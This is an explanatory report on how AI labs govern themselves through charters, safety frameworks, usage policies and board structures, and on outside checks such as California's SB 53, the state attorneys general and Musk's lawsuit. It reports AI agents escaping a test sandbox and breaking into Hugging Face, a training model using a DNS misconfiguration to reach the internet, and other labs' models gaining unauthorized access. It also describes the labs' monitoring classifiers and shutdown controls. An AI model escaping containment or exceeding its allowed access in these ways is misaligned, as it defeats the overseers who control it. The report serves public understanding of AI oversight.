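# AI labs' charters, usage policies and self-imposed safeguards as protection against catastrophe

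## The documents AI labs write for themselves, and the disasters they are meant to prevent

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems publish rules for how they will develop those systems and what customers may do with them. These documents range from a single page of principles to twenty pages of thresholds and procedures. Their most serious stated purpose is to prevent a catastrophe. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has issued every main kind of document, so its texts are easy to compare with one another.

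Self-governance means that a company writes, interprets, enforces and revises the rules that restrict its own conduct. External oversight means that a body the company does not control, such as a regulator, a court or an independent auditor, checks or compels its conduct. The two can overlap. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a plan for handling dangerous capabilities, OpenAI commits to bringing in outside evaluators if it judges that a model needs deeper testing and if good testers are available. The evaluators may be independent, but this is still mostly self-governance because OpenAI decides whether to bring them in.

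### What counts as a catastrophe

A catastrophic outcome is harm on the scale of mass deaths, very large economic damage or lasting loss of human control over AI. People who write rules usually also want a numerical threshold, and the thresholds they choose vary widely.

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI deliberately set this threshold high and says its other safety work deals with many lesser harms. The first version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, had the same dollar figure but gave the number of people only as "many individuals". It also expressly included existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its future, which the 2025 definition no longer mentions.

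A much lower bar stands in the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the statute on large AI developers generally called SB 53. There a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have done one of a few listed things:

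- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

An AI-assisted chemical attack that injured 300 people would count as a catastrophe under California's definition but not under OpenAI's. OpenAI's financial threshold is also at least two hundred times California's, although California counts only property damage while OpenAI includes economic damage of any sort.

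OpenAI now uses both thresholds. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law. In it, OpenAI adopts the figures of 50 fatalities and $1 billion, though the statute also counts serious injuries. OpenAI also warns there that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently.

Loss of human control fits awkwardly into either definition. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes it as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Under SB 53, a model's escape from its developer's control matters only if it could lead to the deaths, injuries or losses specified in the law. A model that nobody could ever switch off again would surely be a catastrophe even before it caused any casualties, which is why the general definition needs its last part.

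### Three routes to catastrophe

The most familiar route to catastrophe is misuse, in which someone outside the lab uses a model for a destructive purpose. OpenAI gives the examples of terrorists who use a model to debug the development of a biological weapon and professional hackers who use one to automate and scale their attacks. A lab can fight misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what customers do and choosing who gets access.

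None of that helps much against loss of control, where the lab's own model does harm that no one asked for. OpenAI calls such a model "misaligned", meaning that its behaviour departs from what its makers intended. The danger can arise inside the lab, before there are any customers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from a sandbox, the isolated computing environment in which the company was testing them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in was not a catastrophe, but it happened without a malicious customer. The next month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited it as a sign of growing risk.

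The remaining route is concentration of power. A lab, or a government that buys from it or commands it, could use AI to gain power that nobody can hold to account. Here the model may work exactly as intended. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", but the safety documents cover this much less than they cover terrorists and runaway models. The *Preparedness Framework* has three "tracked" areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. It mentions malicious insiders in connection with OpenAI's most dangerous models, but has no tracked category for a seizure of power. In 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion, which includes political influence operations, out of the framework and into its other policies. The *Frontier Governance Framework* does cover manipulation of public opinion and elections, with a method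 of assessment that OpenAI calls exploratory. California's legislators excluded lawful activity of the federal government from their definition of catastrophic risk.

The labs' documents cover unaccountable power least, probably because rules against it would have to restrict the labs themselves and their largest potential customers, whereas rules against terrorists restrict other people.

### Five kinds of document

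A charter is a public statement of the purposes and principles a company intends to follow. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with the company's models. A safety framework, such as the *Preparedness Framework*, links levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards the company must have in place. A contract term is a clause in the company's agreement with a particular customer or user. In a joint pledge, several companies make the same promise, often at the invitation of governments.

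| Document | Whom it binds | Who can change it | Who can punish a breach | Routes it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | The company, by its own word | The company | OpenAI's text names nobody | All three, in general terms |
| Usage policy | Customers and users | The company | The company, chiefly by cutting off access | Misuse; concentration of power in part, through limits on state and political uses |
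| Safety framework | The company | The company's leadership, subject to its board | The board; also the State of California, for a framework that SB 53 requires | Misuse and loss of control |
| Contract term | The parties to the agreement | Both parties in a negotiated deal; in practice the company, for standard terms | An arbitrator or a court, if one party brings a claim | Misuse; concentration of power when the customer is a government |
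| Joint pledge | The companies that sign | The signatories, any of which can also walk away | Nobody, apart from the damage to a company's reputation | Mainly misuse and loss of control |

The usage policy is the most one-sided of the five. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the company can cut off access or otherwise penalize customers who break the rules, and it also hears appeals from customers who think it has made a mistake. It can grant chosen partners written exceptions, case by case, for uses it forbids to everyone else. OpenAI announced the current version on 21 October 2026 and put it into force on 20 November.

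Contract terms work differently because two parties have agreed to them and someone else can settle a dispute. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) form an agreement between each individual user and OpenAI OpCo, LLC, a Delaware company, and send disputes to arbitration, a private substitute for a court. One document can also change what another allows. OpenAI bans using its models to train substitutes for them, except where a customer's own agreement expressly permits it. But OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) override the customer's agreement wherever the two conflict. Finding out what a large customer may do therefore requires reading its contract as well as the public policy, and such contracts are often confidential.

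A company enforces its own safety framework. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each model and recommends what to do, and the chief executive or a designee decides. Leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms and can decide without them. A committee of the board of directors can review leadership's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse those decisions. Changes to the framework go through the same process.

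California's SB 53 adds outside enforcement by requiring large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish under it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2025). However, OpenAI names the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the law. Its *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach and which includes practices beyond the legal minimum, is a separate document.

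Joint pledges have the weakest oversight. Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) published an update on how well it was keeping the voluntary commitments it had made at the earlier Bletchley and Seoul summits. The company was reporting on its own conduct, and the arrangement did not require anyone to check the report.

### Values, promises and safeguards

People often quote a line from one of these documents as proof that a lab is or is not protecting the public. How much the line proves depends on whether the lab is stating a value, making a promise that someone can check, or describing a safeguard that works even if people break their promises.

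OpenAI wrote in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", meaning an obligation to act in humanity's interest. This statement of values may well influence how people at the company think. But no single observation would show that OpenAI had broken it, because its leaders could defend almost any decision, even releasing a risky model, as good for humanity in the long run.

For models at the "Critical" level, the higher of its two capability thresholds, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. From that day anyone could ask OpenAI whether the specification existed and, if not, whether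 development had stopped. The stop-and-assist clause in OpenAI's Charter promises help to a safety-conscious rival that is close to building human-level AI first. This promise is harder to test because OpenAI gave only a "typical" trigger for it.

Even the checkable promise has weaknesses. OpenAI itself judges whether a model has crossed the threshold, and it describes that judgment as holistic. It can also rewrite the promise, which could make the rules stricter or weaker. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting it as its models approached or crossed the thresholds.

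One safeguard is to isolate models during training, as OpenAI now does. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes network barriers that cut the whole cluster of training computers off from the internet. If the barriers work, a model inside cannot get out, regardless of what managers intend.

These safeguards do not always work. On 20 September 2026 a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses, and reached the live internet. Automatic monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.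 One technical layer failed and another caught the failure, which is a strong argument for having several, though the account comes from OpenAI itself.

Safeguards also depend on promises. OpenAI's monitoring uses classifiers, programs that score a model's activity for signs of trouble, and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports an estimate that this takes an extra 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, which OpenAI has to keep choosing to provide. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, but that rule is also a promise. OpenAI has also built a shutdown system, the "Control Room", which according to IT之家 can stop further output from research models within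 35 seconds of a command, but someone has to give that command.

Two recent cases show how easily a stated value or aspiration can be mistaken for a safeguard. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, around five values, including honesty and the minimisation of harm. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported the company's admission that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. In September, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express quoted OpenAI as calling safety cases an "aspirational north star". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. By 18 November the company was listing safety cases among the new processes it had introduced. Both statements may be accurate if OpenAI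 has introduced an early form of safety cases, but someone who read only the later one could easily think they were already a finished requirement.

### Why labs write rules for themselves

The most respectable reason for labs to write their own safeguards is that they know more about their models than anyone else. A lab sees what its models can do months before the public does, and outsiders cannot test an unreleased model unless the lab lets them. When Astra approached the Critical level, OpenAI had the test results and the engineers who understood them. A legislature writing the technical thresholds itself would have much poorer information, and the thresholds might be out of date by the time it voted.

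Legislation was also slow. OpenAI published its Charter in 2018 and its first *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. California's governor vetoed an earlier and more demanding AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and SB 53 became law only on 29 September 2025. Legislators wrote in the statute that major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently. They built the law around the documents the companies were already writing.

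Another motive is trust, which OpenAI states explicitly. In the "Building trust" chapter of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company says it wants the public, governments and its industry peers to be able to rely on its adherence to the policy. Employees are also part of this audience, and may ask for a summary of test results and report suspected violations. OpenAI first described the framework to governments in 2023, in a statement for Britain's AI Safety Summit in which it spoke of protecting against "catastrophic outcomes". A public rulebook also gives business customers some idea of what they are buying and what could make them lose access.

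Some rules more plainly serve the company. OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' outputs to train substitutes for them, on the stated grounds that the new model can acquire the capabilities without the safeguards. That concern is real, but the rule would also make sense for a company that cared only about limiting competition.

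## OpenAI's Charter, and who can hold the company to it

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, four and a half years before ChatGPT. It was then a nonprofit research lab with no product to sell and no shareholders, so some of its promises were far easier to make than they would be to keep today. The Charter, which is about a page long, states OpenAI's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI says it would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve this. The commitments follow under four headings.

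### What OpenAI promised in 2018

Under "broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promises to use any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. An outsider would struggle to tell whether OpenAI had broken this promise, because nearly every large sale of AI gives somebody more power and OpenAI decides for itself when the concentration becomes undue. A less frequently quoted promise under the same heading is easier to check. OpenAI says it will "always diligently act to minimize conflicts of interest" among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit.

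Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has produced some evidence on conflicts of interest. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, lists business dealings that the lawsuit brought to light. About two months after OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and board member Adam D'Angelo all hold shares. Altman's stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion. The reviewers call this self-dealing. The stakes alone don't establish a breach, because a director can disclose a conflict and stay out of the decision, and OpenAI promised only to minimize conflicts. But without knowing who took part in which decisions, it is hard to say that OpenAI has been diligent in minimizing them.

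The charter's "Long-term safety" section commits OpenAI to doing the research required to make AGI safe and to driving its adoption by other labs. OpenAI didn't specify how much research it would do, so only a near-total stop would be an obvious breach. The *Report Card* counts four safety-focused teams that OpenAI dissolved over about two years, the last shortly before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. That looks bad, but the count doesn't show whether the teams' work continued elsewhere in the company.

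The commitment under "technical leadership" is easier to check, because anyone can compare OpenAI's models with its rivals'. OpenAI wrote that it must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities, since policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough to address AGI's impact on society. It also has strong commercial reasons to keep up, regardless of the Charter. Even so, it has fallen behind at times. In November 2026, Brockman admitted that OpenAI had barely counted in AI coding for the first half of the year, according to Mint's *OpenAI had 'rough' first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*.

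Finally, under "cooperative orientation", OpenAI promises to cooperate with other research and policy institutions and to provide public goods that help society on the way to AGI. In 2018 this included publishing most of its research. OpenAI warned then that safety and security concerns would probably reduce its publishing, so its later secrecy about how it builds its models broke no promise. It expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important, and it still shares some. *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's statement of 30 November 2026, says the company decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although competitors could learn from it. OpenAI would clearly breach the charter if it stopped sharing safety research altogether, but people would disagree about whether a smaller cutback did so.

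### The promise to stop and assist

The stop-and-assist clause, under the "long-term safety" heading, is much stranger than the rest of the Charter. OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, argues that this commitment distinguishes OpenAI's mission from an ordinary AI company's.

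OpenAI said it made the promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. Two labs close to building AGI each have a reason to skip a month of testing, because the other might finish first in that month. If one drops out, the other can use its lead to be more careful. The promise could help even before then, since a lab that expects its rival to drop out has less need to hurry. This works only if that lab believes the promise, so its wording matters.

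OpenAI didn't say whose values it meant by "value-aligned". The natural reading is that the project must share the aim of AGI that benefits all of humanity, but nearly every lab claims that aim, so the condition would exclude almost nobody. On a stricter reading, OpenAI could rule out any lab that answers to investors, sells to armed forces or takes orders from a government, but that might exclude every serious competitor and arguably OpenAI as well.

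"Safety-conscious" could describe an attitude or a record. Outsiders can judge a record more easily, since they can't observe an attitude, but by 2026 none of the leading labs had a clean record. Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. OpenAI could decide on that basis that neither company is safety-conscious, although the coalition thinks OpenAI's own incident was arguably the most serious.

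OpenAI gave an example of what "comes close" could mean: "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." It said only that a typical condition "might be" this, and left the specifics to case-by-case agreements. Even if OpenAI had adopted the number as a firm rule, no one has a way to measure such a chance. Well-informed people disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, partly because they disagree about what would count as AGI. A system might do most office work better than people but no physical work, and economists could argue for years about whether that was "most economically valuable work".

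### A rival in the lead

OpenAI has already fallen behind a rival by one measure. At the beginning of 2026, Anthropic took three quarters of the spending among some 120,000 companies that used both labs' tools, according to an analysis that Mint reported, though by September the split was roughly even. This didn't trigger the clause, because a lead in sales to businesses is no evidence that a company is two years from AGI.

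Suppose instead that Anthropic announced a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, and that OpenAI believed the figure. Whether this met the sample trigger would depend on what "success" means. If it means building AGI at all, 60% is better than even and the trigger is met. But the clause concerns a project that gets close "before we do", so OpenAI could reasonably take success to mean building AGI first. Suppose OpenAI also gives itself a 60% chance within two years, and treats the two efforts as independent and equally fast. The probability that only Anthropic succeeds in that time is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The probability that both succeed is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and Anthropic comes first in half of those cases, which adds 0.18. Anthropic's chance of building AGI within two years and before OpenAI is therefore 0.42, which is below even.

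Changing the 60% doesn't help, because neither of two evenly matched labs can have a better-than-even chance of finishing first, however close both are to finishing. On this reading the clause could never apply to a neck-and-neck race, which is the situation OpenAI said it was worried about. It would apply only once a rival had pulled clearly ahead and OpenAI's leaders had admitted it. They don't sound likely to admit it soon. According to Not For Private Gain, Altman said in a 2026 interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of that year.

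OpenAI named nobody in the Charter to make this judgment, so in practice it would fall to the chief executive and the board. They would need to know what a competitor's unreleased models could do and how carefully the competitor was handling them. OpenAI has said it lacks that knowledge, complaining in its November 2026 statement of making consequential safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". The chief executive and the board would also have a great deal to lose. Mint reported that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and planning to list its shares in 2027. Announcing that a competitor was about to win would quickly wipe out much of that value.

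OpenAI could assist a rival by handing over its safety research, lending computing power or engineers, or stopping work on new models while continuing to sell the old ones. In the most extreme form of assistance, the two labs would more or less merge. In October 2026 Altman described three possible endgames to staff, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, which relayed a report by The Information. In one of them, the leading labs would merge their work or channel it through an international consortium. He reportedly favoured international oversight but also told staff that OpenAI could not afford to lose ground to competitors. OpenAI might not be able to arrange a merger even if it wanted one. The rival would have to want the help, and competition authorities would take an interest if one of the few leading AI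 companies agreed to stop competing with another.

In principle, OpenAI can reconcile the clause with its promise to stay at the cutting edge. A lab that has fallen far behind has little help to offer, and few people care whether it stops, so OpenAI needs to be near the front. It would compete until the clause was triggered and then stop, and the mission statement allows for success through others. But competing makes stopping harder. To stay in front, OpenAI has raised enormous sums from people who expect a return, signed long contracts for computing power and hired staff who want to win. In its November 2026 statement, it wrote that AI developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally" while they work out common safety standards. That policy is defensible, but it is quite different from the one in the Charter.

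### New principles and a shorter mission statement

On 26 April 2026, Altman set out five principles in *Our principles* (2026): democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a shift of emphasis from a future AGI to present questions of power. Several of the Charter's more specific promises have no counterpart in the new text.

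| Subject | Charter, 2018 | Principles, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated power | Avoid enabling uses that unduly concentrate power | Resist consolidation of power; key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes, and not only from labs |
| A rival close to AGI | Stop competing and start assisting, if the rival meets the conditions | Expect periods of collaboration with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further |
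| OpenAI's own position | Stay at the cutting edge of capabilities | Build huge amounts of infrastructure, cut costs and put general AI in as many hands as possible |
| Conflicts of interest | Diligently minimize them | No counterpart |
| Changing course | The Charter will guide OpenAI throughout AGI's development | Expect to update positions, and be transparent about when, how and why principles change |

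The line about other AGI efforts most resembles the stop-and-assist clause. It covers a wider range of problems and envisages OpenAI pausing its own progress until they are solved. But it is a prediction ("we expect"), whereas the stop-and-assist clause was a commitment, and OpenAI would resume competing afterwards. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) went further in the same direction in *Built for broad benefit*, calling for an international organization that could coordinate the leading labs and make it possible to slow frontier development when needed, because commercial and national competition is hard to escape. OpenAI used to address the danger of a race by saying it would drop out under certain conditions, but it now mostly proposes that everyone slow down together.

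A reasonable argument for the change is that if one lab stops while four others keep racing, the world gains little and may lose the most careful competitor. But a lab can keep a unilateral promise by itself, whereas a call for collective action leaves it free to continue until the others agree.

OpenAI has not deleted the clause. It was still on the Charter page in June 2026, where OpenAI said the Charter describes "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission", and Not For Private Gain found it there again in September. OpenAI (2026) also wrote in its June policy agenda that the five new principles guide its work. So OpenAI had two sets of principles on its website at once, only one of which obliges it to give up a race. Altman does not mention the Charter in his essay. He promised transparency about how and why the company's principles change, so he owes readers an explanation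 of whether the clause still applies.

OpenAI has also rewritten the mission statement in the tax filings that American nonprofits have to make. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the previous version referred to AI that safely benefits humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The latest version, which came with the restructuring into a for-profit company, drops both the word "safely" and the phrase about financial return.

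Critics have emphasized the removal of "safely", and the *Report Card* treats it as the removal of safety from OpenAI's mission. That probably overstates the change. The shorter wording is almost exactly the mission sentence of the 2018 Charter, which never contained "safely" either. The edits are also better evidence of how OpenAI wants to present itself than of its legal obligations, because the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not the statement in its tax filing, defines its legal purpose. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to leave the mission in that certificate unchanged, and Delaware's Department of Justice describes that mission as including the safe development and distribution of AGI.

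### The board that dismissed its chief executive

Until 2025, the power to enforce the Charter lay mainly with the board of the OpenAI nonprofit, which controlled the company's for-profit subsidiary. The directors owed their duty to the mission, and investors had no vote in choosing them. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors used the board's power to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

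Altman's dismissal lasted less than a week. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

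OpenAI's directors had complete legal authority to fire Altman in 2023 and lost anyway, because the staff could leave together and a rich partner was ready to hire them. Many employees also held equity whose value depended on the company staying intact. People often cite this as proof that a nonprofit board cannot control an AI lab, but it is strong evidence only about boards that make a weak case. The directors never accused Altman of a specific breach of the Charter, and they explained themselves so poorly that staff had little reason to take their side. A board that could point to a dangerous model and a broken promise might do better, though its employees would have even more money at stake than in 2023.

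### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI next proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the for-profit. American states supervise charities, so the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, had a say. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. In OpenAI's case these are "all of humanity".

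A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California to protect the charity's assets. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the company accused them of "serious misconceptions" about its plans. By then it had changed those plans under pressure from both attorneys general. In October 2025 its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the main terms:

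- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them, as long as it holds a special class of shares.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore the financial interests of stockholders.
- The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in who controls the company or in the company's mission.
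- The company must publish the Charter, and also a public report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission.
- A San Francisco court settles disputes under the agreement, which neither side can end alone.

The rule on safety and security goes well beyond the usual duty of a public benefit corporation. It may also give the stop-and-assist clause some new legal weight, because OpenAI placed that clause under "long-term safety". If a rival met the clause's conditions, someone could argue that the decision whether to stop was a safety issue, and that directors were therefore forbidden to consider the trillion dollars their shareholders would lose. This argument is better than any available in 2018, but it could easily fail because, as Not For Private Gain points out, OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security".

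The Charter itself has weaker protection. California requires the company to "publish" it and mentions only in passing that it describes the principles the company will use. Delaware's announcement is firmer and describes the company as "using the principles" of the Charter to carry out its mission. The California text identifies the Charter only by its web address, so it is unclear whether OpenAI must keep the 2025 wording or may change the page. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its stated mission or its governance guidelines, but that requirement does not cover the Charter. OpenAI could probably drop the stop-and-assist clause without anyone's permission, though it would then have to explain the change to two attorneys general whose officials meet its leaders regularly.

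The terms on control also have a gap. The nonprofit's board may decide to give up its special shares, and the attorney general would get notice of a change of control but has no express right to forbid it, though he reserves his other legal powers. The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from the coalition Not For Private Gain, calls the result "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original proposal. The Fletcher School reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he had secured concessions to keep charitable assets for their intended use and predicted that OpenAI would put safety first. It also noted that a share listing would increase the pressure on OpenAI to make money.

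In September 2026, the coalition reviewed the terms one by one and rated the duty to publish the Charter as met. It listed three terms as potentially breached: the rule on safety decisions, the duty to supply the nonprofit with resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. It could only presume compliance with many of the others, because the relevant contracts and meetings are confidential. The attorneys general can see more than the public and have standing to act. Bonta's office was already investigating the Hugging Face break-in in September 2026, two months before California's lawsuit.

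### The committee that can halt a release

According to the California Attorney General, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board can require safeguards, up to and including halting a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the company and the nonprofit is supposed to give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and see its papers.

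Kolter testified in May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said it had met no resistance. This is evidence that the arrangement works for at least some releases, though the public doesn't know which models he meant or what worried the committee about them.

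The agents responsible for the Hugging Face break-in were running in an internal test, so a power to halt releases couldn't have stopped them. The committee also oversees model development, but it can only intervene in what it hears about. OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required". When the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed this kind of testing three days later. Not For Private Gain, which recounts these events, could not establish whether anyone had told the committee. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation.

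A few part-time directors would have trouble following events at that speed under any rules. The coalition found no public sign that the committee has its own staff. The company isn't solely to blame for this, because it must give the nonprofit reasonable resources for free, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. But nine of that board's 11 members also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. The nonprofit was required to add a second separate director, after Kolter, and it appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". If the other directors agree, they are unlikely to assign a large staff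 to check on the company.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk made the most ambitious attempt to enforce OpenAI's early promises in court. He helped found OpenAI in 2015 and launched a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the founding mission and enriched themselves. He based his case on promises from the founding years, not on the Charter, which OpenAI published after he had left its board. He asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring.

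Elon Musk lost his suit against OpenAI on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation. The jury found that he had sued too late and did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Fortune, 2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it (Michigan Public, 2026). The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains that the law allowed three years for a claim of breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk argued that he had understood the full extent of the change at OpenAI only in 2023, and OpenAI replied that he should have known much earlier. Musk said he would appeal.

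No court has said whether OpenAI kept its founding promises. The time limit for suing is a problem for any future case, because a company usually leaves its founding ideals through steps that each look minor or justified, and by the time the whole change is obvious, it may be too late to sue over the steps that mattered. Few people could sue at all, since most of humanity never gave OpenAI any money or signed anything with it. Musk's suit was still useful for oversight because it produced testimony about the committee's two delays and disclosures about directors' outside shareholdings.

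### Employees

In 2023 OpenAI's staff showed that they could overrule its board. They might use the same power to hold the company to its Charter, but they would have to act together, and those who left in 2026 did so one at a time. Days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, announced that he was leaving. David Robinson, who worked on the public reports about its models' safety, left later in the year. According to Mint's *Who is David Robinson?*, he had written that things at OpenAI were changing by the day but that he did not know "whether we are changing fast enough". Outsiders can learn from a resignation like this that something may be wrong, but the company then has one fewer worried person on its staff.

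Employees who stay can report what they see, if the law and their contracts let them. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. California's SB 53 now protects employees who work on catastrophic risks when they report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The protection covers only dangers to the public and violations of the statute, so an employee who believed just that OpenAI was ignoring its promise to assist a rival would probably have to rely on persuading colleagues.

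### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, tried to solve the same problem without a charity. It has been a public benefit corporation from the start. In 2023 it announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company but hold a special class of shares. These shares let them elect one of Anthropic's directors at first and eventually a majority. Christiano, now on the OpenAI nonprofit's board, was one of the original trustees.

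Anthropic's trustees are more clearly separate from the company than OpenAI's directors are, since OpenAI's two boards overlap almost entirely. But the trustees' power is less direct. They choose directors, who then run the company, whereas OpenAI's committee can itself halt a release. Anthropic also built in a way for a sufficiently large supermajority of its stockholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defended this as a safeguard in case an experimental design went wrong, but it also lets the investors whom the trust is supposed to restrain remove that restraint if enough of them agree.

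Mint reported that by November 2026 Anthropic had filed a prospectus and was preparing to list its shares as soon as that month. A listing could make the override harder to use, because thousands of small shareholders are harder to organize into a supermajority than a handful of large ones. But it would also let anyone with enough money start buying votes. Which effect is stronger depends on how Anthropic divides votes among its classes of shares.

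A listing also lets more shareholders sue. Under Delaware law, shareholders who sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose must together own at least 2% of it. Once the shares trade on a national exchange, a holding worth $2 million is enough. The same will be true of OpenAI if it lists in 2027. A pension fund or a wealthy critic could then buy enough shares to sue either company, although judges give directors wide latitude in how they balance profit and purpose. The two attorneys general have power over OpenAI because it began as a charity. Anthropic was never a charity, so it has no equivalent overseers.

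## What usage policies forbid, and what they leave out

In its Charter, OpenAI made promises about its own conduct, but its usage policy binds users, from a student with a ChatGPT account to a bank that builds the models into its software. The version in force since 20 November 2026 has five groups of rules, plus clauses on exceptions and resellers.

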